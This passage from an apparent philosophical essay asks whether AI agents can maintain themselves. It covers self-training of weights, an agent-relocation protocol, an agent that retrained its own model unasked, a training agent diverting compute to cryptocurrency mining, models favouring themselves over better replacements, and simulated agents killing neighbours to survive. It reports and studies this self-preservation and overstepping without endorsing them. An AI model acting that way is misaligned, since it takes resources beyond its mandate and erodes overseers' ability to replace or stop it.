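The OpenLife agents faced a practical version of this problem when they tried to tell whether a message came from an agent running on its own or from a person prompting a model and passing off the result. Sami proposed a proof of life with three parts, and the other agents adopted it. An agent shows that it passed an authentication gateway by itself, that it has a continuous record of running on its own budget, and that established agents recognize it as the same peer as before. For the last part, the agents sign hashes of one another's memory, which are short codes that change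 if the memory changes.

Masumori and colleagues also designed a protocol called Escape Pod. If an agent's host seems to have failed, the other agents must agree that it has before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. The researchers report no case of an agent using the protocol.

Perrier and Bennett note that a company has no body and remains the same company through stable institutions such as the law. These arrangements do a similar job for agents on a small scale. Signatures can establish which agent is which, but a hash cannot distinguish an agent from an exact copy, since both have the same memory. Requiring the group to agree that the old host is dead makes it less likely that two copies run at once, but that depends on the group's judgement.

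Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties identity to the network's weights instead. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, far too small to handle language. A fixed procedure computes all the weights from the agent's private key, so a different key gives a different network. When Suzuki registers an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain, its program receives a fingerprint of the weights and a proof that they came from the key, but not the key itself. For each later step, the program requires a new proof that the agent used weights with that fingerprint, and a signature made with the key. When Suzuki tried to advance an agent with substitute weights, the program rejected the attempt.

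One agent, alice, completed 166 steps in 2.36 days, and the blockchain rejected none of them. The software on its host restarted twice, once after a network outage, and each time alice resumed from its last recorded step. Its weights were random numbers that never changed, and it paid nothing to stay active.

A different agent, charlie, did pay such a charge. At each of charlie's 168 steps, the program took 10,000 lamports (billionths of a Solana coin) from its account. The balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000 lamports, enough for 32 more steps before it reached the floor at which the program refuses to continue. Suzuki calls the charge metabolic, and tested the floor by draining another agent's account until the program stopped that agent.

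In August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change these programs. Nobody can now waive charlie's charge, although anyone can put more money into the account. OpenLife's researchers, by contrast, could relax its budget rule at any time. Charlie's charge is still a rule that somebody wrote about the agent, and an agent that reaches the floor doesn't fall apart.

Suzuki acknowledges that the agents earn nothing and that the coins on the test network have no value. The operator supplies the starting balance, pays the transaction fees, holds the private key and runs the computer that produces the proofs. The operator also holds the key that vouches for charlie's inputs. Suzuki therefore claims only that an agent is an individual in the sense that it is identifiable and persists under its key. To have norms of its own, Suzuki says, an agent would have to produce the organization whose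 survival sets those norms. The weights come from the key but do nothing to maintain it.

Some of these gaps are useful. Suzuki warns that if an agent earned its own money, kept its key hidden from its operator and created child agents, no single operator could stop it any longer. Suzuki therefore wants a system for pausing agents by group vote to be in place before anyone lets an agent both earn money and create child agents.

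The key also does not determine how many individuals there are. Anyone who copies it gains full control of the agent and can compute the same weights. The key's holder could register it under another program or on another blockchain, creating a second agent with identical weights and its own history.

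## Updating its own weights

Suzuki's agents kept the same weights throughout their runs, and so did the agents that earned money or moved between servers. People had trained the networks that chose their actions. An agent that retrained itself would make part of the machinery that does its work, which it cannot do by paying rent or copying files.

### How the loop runs

In ordinary training, people supply the text that a model learns from. In self-training, the model writes some of it. One round has three steps:

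1. Output: y ~ p(y | x, θ)
2. Data: D = S(y)
3. Update: θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ, D)

The model, with weights θ, reads an input x and writes an output y, sampled from the probabilities p that its weights give to possible replies. A selection step S turns the outputs into training data D, for instance by discarding wrong answers. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts this data, and ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A program called the optimizer then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. The model writes its next output with the new weights, and the loop repeats.

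| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Weights θ | Outside at first, from the developer's training; partly from the model after each round |
| Input x | Outside: documents, questions, customers |
| Output y | The model |
| Selection S | Usually outside, through answer keys or human choice, though some models grade their own answers |
| Loss L | Outside: the designers choose it |
| Optimizer and learning rate η | Outside, though some systems let the model set η |
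| Hardware that does the arithmetic | Outside |

In the simplest version, the model supplies only the output. Researchers have since let models supply more of the other terms, and recent systems differ mainly in which terms the model supplies.

### From rewriting code to rewriting weights

Some systems known for rewriting themselves don't change their weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Its name recalls Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that would rewrite itself once it had proved the change useful. The Darwin version tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful. Its language model stays the same, so the agent changes only its scaffold.

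OpenLife also doesn't change the model's weights. One background process has the model describe in words how its recent actions turned out, and another revises the policy file when the same lesson keeps recurring. The agent can follow the new policy or ignore it. Masumori and colleagues avoided a numerical reward because a single score would have reintroduced the fixed objective they wanted to remove. Sami's experience therefore changed the text the model read on waking, while the weights stayed as Anthropic had released them.

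In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a short passage, and the model lists things that follow from it. The optimizer trains the model on the passage and the notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers reward the notes that lead to the best answers, so the model learns to write better ones. Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of rewards, the model scored 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

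In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model also chose how to train, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 before it had practised making these choices. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve under the best settings people had found, so the result measures how well it chose settings and provides little evidence about its performance on hard puzzles.

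The loop in SEAL is less continuous than the three steps suggest. During the reward training, each updated model is used only to score the notes that produced it, and the next round starts from weights that have not been trained on the passage. When the researchers did apply one update after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, occurs because new training changes the weights that held the old knowledge and partly overwrites it.

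Later work concentrates on that problem. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose which of its own layers each update should change. Each update alters the model that will choose the next layers, so the training covers whole series of updates. The model learned to choose a few layers at a time, mostly ones where small changes strongly affect the loss, and it retained more than models trained on the same material in the usual way.

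Many released models store each weight in rounded form, as one of sixteen values multiplied by a scale, so many exact values round to the same stored one. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) add new knowledge by changing weights only within these rounding ranges, so that rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. Without further measures, a model kept 19.3% of what it had learned on its first task after five later updates. Mixing some of the earlier material into each new round raised this to 84.8%. But the room for changes runs out unless the operator rounds the weights again, and new learning gets harder. In one run of six tasks on a larger model, with regular re-rounding, the model's score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last. The paper's subtitle refers to models that update their own weights, but the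 researchers chose what each update taught.

An agent can also start the training itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes a coding agent that was told to fix an application's wrong answers. Nobody had told it to train anything, but it retrained the model that ran both the application and future instances of the agent.

The newest system, from November 2026, does not use the optimizer. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to mathematics practice problems. The model could run code on the weights and test itself up to twenty times per session, but the software blocked every form of training. Instead of step 3, the model wrote a short program to change its weights.

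The model's main fault was that it often failed to end its answers. In one session, 80.5% of them ran past the length limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. Its best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran over the limit, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. Among smaller models from the same family, one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and two with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights and stopped working.

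The 27-billion-weight model made this edit in the last of eight sessions. It withdrew its changes in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three, with each new edit replacing the last. Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself. Fan and colleagues list that as a next step.

Such edits may add little new ability. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient descent on 50 of a small model's own answers raised its mathematics score from 15% to 40–45% by changing as few as 140 weights. The edit stopped the model from getting stuck in loops but gave it no new skill. The edit by Fan and colleagues' model probably worked similarly, since many of the answers it finished were already right.

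### The case for closure

Money failed the closure test because it is a flow, and a rented server failed because it does not help produce the next server. Weights do better on both counts.

A model's weights steer the writing of its notes and stay the same while it writes. When the optimizer trains on those notes, they steer the changes to the weights and are still there afterwards. The weights therefore help produce the notes that help produce the next weights, with no payroll or technician in between. The loop also has the slow-acting constraint that closure requires, because SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to update a model and score the result, and the updated weights could then serve for months.

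Self-training is a better candidate for self-maintenance than the loop between an agent's wallet key and its running process. The key and the process only copy and authorize each other, while each round of self-training produces new weights, which determine nearly everything the agent does.

The loop is still closed even though GPT-4.1's notes worked almost as well. In the same way, a healthy pancreas makes insulin for its own body even though people with diabetes can inject insulin made in a factory. The chips and the optimizer come from outside, but this doesn't matter much because a closed system can rely on outside constraints. In any case, Fan and colleagues have removed the optimizer.

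### Changing and maintaining

The closure test requires maintenance, and a system can change a part without maintaining it. For the weights to depend on the notes in Montévil and Mossio's sense, the notes would have to help produce features that the weights need to work. A model already has those features before SEAL updates it, since it can read, write and answer questions. The update gives it a fact about one passage. If the notes never reached the optimizer, the model would keep working as before.

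Stored weights are not precarious. They would persist without updates, so the updates do not maintain them. The water cycle failed to count as self-maintaining for the same reason, since water would keep circulating even if it left the ground unchanged.

Forgetting looks like an exception, because it is a real loss and mixing in old material reverses much of it. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the later updates caused the loss, so the model would not have needed the repair without them. A defender could reply that much biological wear also comes from use, as when hard exercise damages muscle fibres that the body then mends. That is true, but an animal has to move to eat, while a model can stop training and avoid both the damage and the need for repair.

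Fan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to maintenance. They copied the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with noise 200 times as strong as the normal spread of the matrix's values. The damaged copy solved no problems. They told the original model that some values in the copy were corrupt, but not which ones. It measured the matrices, found one whose largest value was 1,397 times its typical value, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the faulty matrix would have raised the copy's score to 55.0%, so capping the healthy matrices lowered it.

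The copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image problems, which the model had not used to find the repair. The repair did not restore the original values, just as scar tissue does not restore the original skin. This is not an objection on the organizational account, because the relevant features are the ones that let the part do its job.

A bigger difficulty is that the undamaged model did all the reasoning and repaired a damaged copy. The copy could not solve a single problem, so it could hardly have found the fault itself. Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician who falls ill and treats themself, but a healthy physician treating a twin is a closer comparison. If the model and its copy count as one lineage, the lineage repaired one of its members, but researchers had caused the damage and set up the repair session.

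### A toy example

An invented case separates improvement from maintenance. An agent starts with a competence of 100, which might stand for the number of jobs it can do in a week. In a changing world, each step makes 10% of its competence obsolete, as software gets new versions and customers want new things. Self-training, when the agent does it, then adds 12% to whatever remains. One step with training therefore takes the agent from 100 to 90 and then to 100.8, since 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008. After ten steps, the four combinations look like this:

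| | The world changes | The world stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 35 | 100 |
| Self-training adds 12% a step | 108 | 311 |

In the unchanging world, training triples the agent's competence but maintains nothing, because an agent that never trained would still be at 100. In the changing world, training raises competence only from 100 to 108, but it does maintain something, because without it the agent would have lost two thirds of its ability. To stay at 100, the agent must gain 11.1% a step, because 0.90 × 1.111 is almost exactly 1.

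Retraining maintains the fit between the agent and its surroundings. An agent that doesn't retrain has the same weights at step ten as at the start, and its competence would return to 100 if the old software and customers came back. The fit therefore depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent can change only itself.

Fit can still affect whether the agent keeps running if other loops depend on that fit. Suppose the agent needs a competence of 60 to earn enough for its compute. Without training, its competence falls to 59 at the fifth step, and it can no longer pay for its ordinary work or for further training. With training, its competence stays well above 60. Training then helps maintain the conditions that make training possible, which satisfies the contribution test. But the agent passes because it has to earn the money for its compute. If someone else paid, it would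 not need training to keep running.

The 12% gain may also be hard to sustain. In one run, Liu and colleagues' model lost about half its ability to learn new material over six tasks, or roughly 13% per task if the decline was steady. If the toy agent's gains shrank at that rate, its second update would add only 10.4%, already too little to maintain its competence, which would be about 87 and falling by the sixth step.

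The agent also needs outside information to learn of the change, because a model that trains only on its own ideas cannot find out that a program has a new version. Zweiger and colleagues similarly regard methods in which a model grades itself as limited by how well the model can already judge, and they see more promise in learning from outside data. Needing outside data does not count against the agent, since animals also take in what they cannot make. But in existing systems, people have usually already decided what the material is for. Each SEAL passage comes with questions and correct answers, which Zweiger and colleagues name as a limitation. They suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context.

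### Can a program produce itself by updating numbers?

The objection that changing is not maintaining depends on the assumption that production involves more than writing new values. Connor and Defant (2026) deny this assumption in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*. They present Minary, a small mathematical system, as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic program, meaning one that produces itself in Maturana and Varela's sense.

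Minary is a panel of judges with a memory. In one example, five judges with names such as the Technician and the Fan assess 19 subjects, among them physics, modern art and brand voice. Each judge has a fixed competence score between 0 and 1 for each subject, and these scores form a table, C. A second table, Δ, starts at zero and holds a running correction for every judge and subject. At each step, three subjects come up at random, each with a random signal, and the following happens:

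1. For each of the three subjects, a judge's response is the signal minus the judge's competence score, plus the stored correction.
2. Each judge averages the three responses into a single number.
3. The system takes the average over all the judges and works out d, the difference between that average and each judge's own number.
4. For the three subjects, the new correction is 98% of the old one plus 2% of d.

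In the first step of the example, one judge, the Executive Director, averages −0.3435, and the panel averages −0.2695. The difference, d, is 0.0740, and the correction moves from zero to 0.00148.

Every judge receives the same signals, so the signals cancel when the system subtracts one average from the other. The corrections depend on the competence scores, earlier corrections and which subjects came up, but not on the signals. Connor and Defant conclude that the system makes its own memory but still responds to its surroundings, because the panel's verdict depends on the signals. They also prove that the corrections settle into a single stable pattern of variation wherever they start, and give a formula for its average.

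They anticipate the objection that updating a table is nothing like a cell making proteins. They argue that the components in a computer are states, so self-production could only mean producing the state that gives a system its identity. Requiring a program to make its own code or hardware, they argue, would rule out every program in advance. They add that a program which prints its own source code replicates without maintaining anything, and that nobody thinks such a program is alive.

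They are right that no running program makes its own chips. A more modest requirement is that the state help to maintain something it depends on, and their own formula suggests that Δ does not. The average correction depends on how the judges' competence scores differ. If all the judges had the same scores, it would be zero, and any corrections already in the memory would fade away. So the memory depends on the competence scores but does nothing to maintain them. Similarly, a standing wave behind a rock in a stream forms again after someone breaks it up with a paddle, because the rock is still there.

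In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the memory is a constraint that the system produces but that does not help produce the system's other constraints. Connor and Defant's argument also rests mostly on independence from signals, which is a different property from closure. A clock's hands are unaffected by the weather but do not maintain the clock, while a cell maintains itself even though its chemistry depends heavily on what it takes in.

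Connor and Defant also argue that the memory persists while judges come and go, but by their theorem it would drift toward whatever pattern the new judges' scores determined. They add that if someone froze the memory, the system would still process signals but would no longer be the same system over time. However, a system that keeps working when its supposed self-production stops does not need that production. Self-trained weights fail for the same reason, though they have a better claim to self-production than the memory does because they at least help produce the data that changes them.

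### Habits without a metabolism

Barandiaran and Almendros's network of habits offers a different way for a program to maintain itself, because it doesn't require the parts to break down as proteins do. The idea owes much to *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran. Barandiaran and Almendros say the network develops through changes that activity makes in the brain, the body and the surroundings. Habits also support one another, as when someone who writes every morning reads in the evening to have something to write about. On this view, an act goes well or badly depending on whether it helps maintain the network it belongs to.

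A model with frozen weights cannot form habits of this kind, but a self-training model can, because training on what it has written makes it more likely to write similar things later. In a model that never stopped learning, old skills would also be somewhat like habits, lasting only as long as something kept exercising them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model lost most of its ability on its first task when later training left that task out, and kept most of it when the training included some practice. This loss counts in favour of calling the agent self-maintaining, although it seemed irrelevant to whether weights need upkeep because the agent's own training caused it.

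Each existing system has only half of what the habit view requires. What a person practises depends largely on the other things they do. But in Liu and colleagues' system, the researchers chose which old material to mix in, and SEAL rewarded notes according to an answer key. OpenLife's agents, by contrast, choose most of what they do but cannot change their weights. An agent that lived as sami does and trained on its own record would be the best candidate for a self-maintaining network of habits, and none of these groups has built one.

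Vieira and Gabora (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*. They apply the mathematics of autocatalytic sets to thought, replacing molecules with ideas that prompt the formation of other ideas. They find limited networks of this kind in current AI systems, tied to a single task, but none that persists across contexts. Weight updates would be one way to make such a network last.

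Habits can also sustain themselves without doing any good. On one problem, Fan and colleagues' unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times before it reached the length limit. Each repetition presumably made the next more likely, much as one panic attack makes another more likely. If an agent trained on its own output without filtering it, such a loop could spread to everything it did. A defender of the habit view can say that the loop is bad for the agent because it displaces other habits. That answer is convincing for a person with a job and friends, but less so for a program that has few other habits to lose.

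The remaining doubt is whether habits could have norms of their own in something without a metabolism, since every known network of habits belongs to a living body. Hunger strikers, who put a commitment ahead of food, are strong evidence for the view that the norms of habit and metabolism can conflict. But a hunger strike is a sacrifice because the striker can lose both bodily health and the commitment. The nearest equivalent for a self-training agent would be to keep practising a skill that nobody had told it was important, even when doing so lost it the income it needed for compute.

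## Acquiring resources for a goal set by someone else

An agent instructed only to sell research reports still has reasons to save money, avoid shutdown and rent a spare server, because it can't sell reports if it crashes or runs out of money. This looks much like a squirrel storing nuts for the winter. The usual objection to this comparison is that the agent looks after itself in order to sell reports, while the squirrel's survival doesn't have to serve anything else.

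### A means to almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine predicts that there would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it, so it protects itself, even if it has no wish to live. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals converge on the same means.

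Most possible goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can bring about any one of ten outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown, and the other nine require it to keep running. If its goal ranks the outcomes at random, shutdown comes first for one goal in ten, so a competent system would avoid shutdown for the other nine. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results along these lines in 2021. The argument is weaker for actual agents, because people don't pick goals at random and can pick one that favours stopping when the job is finished.

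The same reasoning implies that the system should sometimes let itself be replaced. It has a reason to continue only while

G_run > G_stop

where G_run is how much of its goal it predicts will come about if it keeps running, and G_stop is how much it predicts if it stops. Once the reports are finished, or a better agent is ready to take over the writing, the reason disappears.

On the organizational account, sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium going, not because it serves a further goal set by someone else. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) holds that the primary goal of any organism is to go on existing and that algorithms will always remain tools. That "always" goes further than the organizational account, because Mossio and colleagues leave open whether a non-living system could have functions, although every case they know of is alive.

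*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) draws the main line elsewhere, reserving the word "agent" for systems whose actions depend on what they have learned as individuals, as a cat's do. It excludes self-driving laboratories, in which software proposes hypotheses, designs experiments for robots to run, and learns from the results, because people prescribe what the laboratory does. It also excludes single-celled organisms, because their nature prescribes how they try to survive. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats an AI's purpose as a matter of interpretation. Interpreters might derive it from the designers' intentions, from whatever promotes the AI's own survival, as with a wasp, or from the combination of people and AI, and the best choice is the one that gives them the most knowledge. The organizational account does not allow this choice, because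 it ties a system's goals to what the system's activity maintains.

To tell whether an agent is acquiring resources for itself or for a goal set by someone else, we can check where the goal came from, whether someone can replace it, who gets the surplus, and what the agent does when its task and its survival conflict.

### Where the goal came from

An agent's goal usually comes from a person who wrote a prompt or chose a training reward. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares such goals to the function of a bed. An oak grows and feeds itself by nature, but its wood becomes a bed only because someone makes it into one, and silicon likewise serves users only because people design it to.

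Having been designed by someone else can't disqualify an agent on the organizational account, which looks at how a system works now and not at how it came about. Mossio and colleagues accept that, as a result, a part that natural selection favoured but that no longer does anything useful has lost its function, and that a part that has only just begun to help maintain the animal already has one. If a function doesn't require an evolutionary history, having been designed should not rule one out.

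Organisms can maintain themselves even when people have shaped them for a purpose. Breeders shaped the border collie to herd sheep, but its heart still pumps blood to keep the dog alive. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, after working out which ones it needed. People chose its genome, but the cell makes its own enzymes and, like any other cell, dies without food.

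The collie also shows that one animal can have goals from both sources. Breathing keeps the dog alive, but a collie that never herds sheep lives as long as one that does, so herding serves the shepherd. Breeders have influenced both its lungs and its instincts, so the difference is whether the dog needs the activity to maintain itself.

Mossio and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar way to tell a biological part from an artefact, based on upkeep rather than design. An organism's activity both produces its parts and maintains them, whereas a hammer keeps its shape without the people who made it. A thatched roof fits neither case neatly, because people must keep replacing it.

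Critics have replied that the organizational account does depend on history in the case of reproduction, since an animal makes semen today only because of what its father's semen did. Even if they are right, the relevant history is of self-maintenance passing from parent to offspring, and a system that people designed could have such a history after the first generation.

A goal that nobody assigned to an agent is not necessarily the agent's own. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, reports that an agent in training diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for it. The team was already supplying the agent's compute, so the agent did not need the proceeds to keep running. An intrinsic goal, in the organizational sense, comes from how a system keeps itself in existence, and a habit that training produces by accident may have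 nothing to do with that.

### Whether someone can replace it

An operator can change an agent's goal by editing one line of its prompt, so that it sells poems instead of reports or gives away all its money. The weights, scaffold, server and wallet stay the same, but what used to count as failure now counts as success. Nobody can change what is good or bad for a bacterium this way, since making sugar bad for it would require rebuilding its metabolism.

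Masumori and colleagues made this kind of change to their six OpenLife agents in late April 2026. OpenClaw's instructions had described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. This is the sort of explicit counteraction Omohundro had in mind. The researchers removed this text and described the agents instead as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the stored conversations that the agents read.

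They then looked at about 10,500 messages the agents posted on the chat platform Discord. They counted a message as a reaction if someone had written to the agent in the preceding 15 minutes, and otherwise as spontaneous. Almost all the early messages were reactions. After the change, spontaneous messages rose steeply, and their share stayed high even when the daily allowance began to limit the agents' activity.

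Masumori and colleagues think the new instructions plausibly drove much of this rise. But they made several other changes during the run, and they say they cannot cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new description. The agents could also learn from the internet that they were part of an artificial life experiment. The measure is also rough, since a reply sent twenty minutes late would count as spontaneous.

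The change could reflect a tendency the agent already had or a role that people gave it. Masumori and colleagues say that they wanted to make autonomy possible, not to program it, and deleting the ban on self-preservation fits that aim. The new description fits it less well, because telling a language model that it is a living thing gives it a role, and living things in stories generally try to stay alive. To the extent that the description caused the change, the agent's own survival was an external objective, which people had supplied just as they had earlier supplied the role of assistant.

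#### Which self a model defends

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test. They told a model that it was the software a company was using, showed it the test scores of a possible replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. Then they gave it the same scores and told it that it was the replacement. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the replacement was better on average, by up to five percentage points. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system but switching when it played the replacement.

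A model that judged only by the scores would never favor itself both as the old system and as its replacement. Of 23 models, 13 did so in more than 40% of scenarios, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models raised switching costs and operational risks when they were the old system but dismissed those costs when they were the replacement. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge as outsiders, the verdicts mostly matched what the models had recommended as the replacement, so the old-system role caused most of the distortion.

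Instrumental convergence prompted the test but doesn't explain the result well. The comparison of G_run with G_stop implies that a system working for the company's benefit should welcome a better successor. A norm that came from the model's own upkeep wouldn't explain the result either, because the weights are the same in both roles and a sentence in the prompt determines which system the model defends. Another sentence can change what the model treats as part of that system. When the researchers described the replacement to one reasoning model as a fine-tuned version of the old system, its rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7%.

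None of these models maintained itself, so the test shows how easily a prompt can give a model a "self", not what a self-maintaining agent would do. Migliarini and colleagues also warn that their score measures preferences, not motives. Even a low score is hard to interpret, because in a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to nearly any replacement, including some with lower benchmark scores than its own.

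#### Crickets that jump into water

Organisms can have their goals replaced too. Some hairworms grow inside crickets and, once mature, cause them to jump into water, where the worm swims away and the cricket often drowns. The cricket keeps the same organs and metabolism, but its behaviour now serves the worm.

Drowning is still bad for the cricket, because its tissues need air. If an operator tells an agent that rents its model and server to give away its money by noon, that instruction is bad only by the standard of the old prompt, which is gone, or of the operator's wishes, which have changed. An agent that rebuilt the machinery it ran on would have another standard, whatever its prompt said. So if someone can replace a system's goal, that shows the goal is external, but not that the system has no others.

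Some goals are hard to replace because training has built them into the weights, but that doesn't make them the agent's own. Similarly, someone else chose the tune a music box plays, even though changing it requires a new cylinder.

### Who keeps the surplus

When an agent earns more than it costs to run, where the surplus goes might show whom it works for. Qu and colleagues describe three wallet arrangements, in which the surplus stays with each copy of the agent, goes into a common wallet, or is split with the developer. With a common wallet, the developer can restrain the copies by withdrawing the money they need. The split works like a tax that each copy starts to pay when its private balance passes a threshold.

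Suppose that one copy earns $50 a day and spends $20 on compute, leaving $30. Suppose also that the tax begins when the private balance reaches $600, which takes 20 days, and that it takes half of each day's surplus from then on. After 30 days, the money would be here:

| Arrangement | In the agent's private wallet | In a wallet the developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Own wallet | $900 | $0 |
| Shared wallet | $0 | $900 |
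| Private wallet with tax | $750 | $150 |

Something can have intrinsic goals even if someone else takes the surplus it produces. A dairy cow gives far more milk than a calf would drink, and the farmer sells it. The cow serves the farmer but still maintains itself, and its heart has the same function as a wild ox's. Similarly, an agent with a shared wallet, rather than its own, could work for the developer and still have intrinsic goals.

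Keeping the surplus also doesn't prove that an agent is working for itself, because saving often serves a goal set by someone else. A charitable foundation can reinvest its income for a century and still exist to carry out its founder's wishes. Bostrom's paperclip machine might save every dollar for years to build a bigger factory and make more paperclips later.

It is more useful to look at what the surplus becomes. A squirrel turns extra food into fat, new tissue and young, which are part of its organization or continue it. An agent's extra money stays in an account until the agent spends it. If the agent bought and maintained its own machine, the surplus would go into something its activity depended on, whereas money spent on advertising the reports would go back into the job.

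The idea of a surplus also depends on upkeep being separate from work, and for agents the two mostly aren't separate. A person who lies still all day uses well over half the energy of someone leading an ordinary sedentary life, whereas an idle agent needs little more than disk space. Nearly all the costs that Qu and colleagues list, such as model calls, outside tools and failed attempts, come from doing something. A cow makes milk from what is left after it uses much of its food to stay alive, but an agent needs almost nothing for upkeep, so most of what looks like its cost of living is the cost of its work.

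### When the task and survival conflict

Suppose the agent has one dollar left. It can spend the dollar on finishing the last report and then stop for good, or leave the report unfinished and run a little longer. It should finish the report if it runs only to produce reports, but if persistence is a separate norm, one might expect it to keep running instead.

Many organisms also put something else ahead of their own survival. Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to spawn, and they die soon afterwards. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die around the time the eggs hatch. So putting a task ahead of survival doesn't show that the goal came from someone else.

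Saborido and colleagues can explain these cases because they treat parents and offspring as stages of one self-maintaining organization. The salmon dies, but its spawning helps maintain an organization that outlasts it. A worker honeybee is harder to explain. She usually dies after stinging a mammal, and workers rarely have offspring, so her death protects her mother and sisters rather than descendants of her own. Counting the sting as self-maintenance seems to require treating the whole colony as the system that maintains itself, but Saborido and colleagues developed their account of reproduction so that it would not depend on such larger systems.

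The argument about the salmon could also apply to an agent that shut itself down to leave more money for its copies, though copied files lack the material link between generations that Saborido and colleagues require. Either way, a system's willingness to end itself for a goal other than its own survival doesn't show that the goal came from outside.

#### Agents under scarcity

The reverse case, in which an agent drops its task to stay in existence, has received more attention. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each move used two units of energy, staying still used one, and reaching a food source gave fifty. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions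 explained these rules but set no goal. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps.

In one experiment, two agents began next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or led through poison, and the instructions warned that an agent stepping on the poison would soon die. The published percentages correspond to six trials for each model in each condition:

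| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked after the prompt called it a game | Went for the treasure by a safe path | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
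| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

An agent that killed a neighbour with 20 units of energy left would gain at most 20 more turns of standing still. Some agents still did it, and one told its victim there were "no hard feelings". Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gave energy to its neighbour in five of six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival-oriented habits of reasoning from the human writing they are trained on, which is full of such reasoning. When they added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attacks fell from five to one. They interpret this drop as a sign that its aggression had been genuine and not a game strategy. With so few trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence made no difference.

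The sentence was also true. The energy was a number in a simulation, and nothing about how OpenAI ran GPT-4o depended on it. The two agents in a trial also appear to have run on the same model, so when one killed the other, this changed which character the program went on using but did not affect the model behind both. The agents were therefore not protecting the organization that kept them running.

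The poison experiment does not clearly show that agents put their survival before their task. Models that always obeyed got about 6.7 steps north on average, compared with about 14 for most models when the path was safe, presumably because the poison killed them partway. An agent that refused may have been putting survival first, but it may also have worked out that it could not bring back the treasure if it died. GPT-4o mini, which obeyed in only half of the safe trials, may not have been weighing the danger at all.

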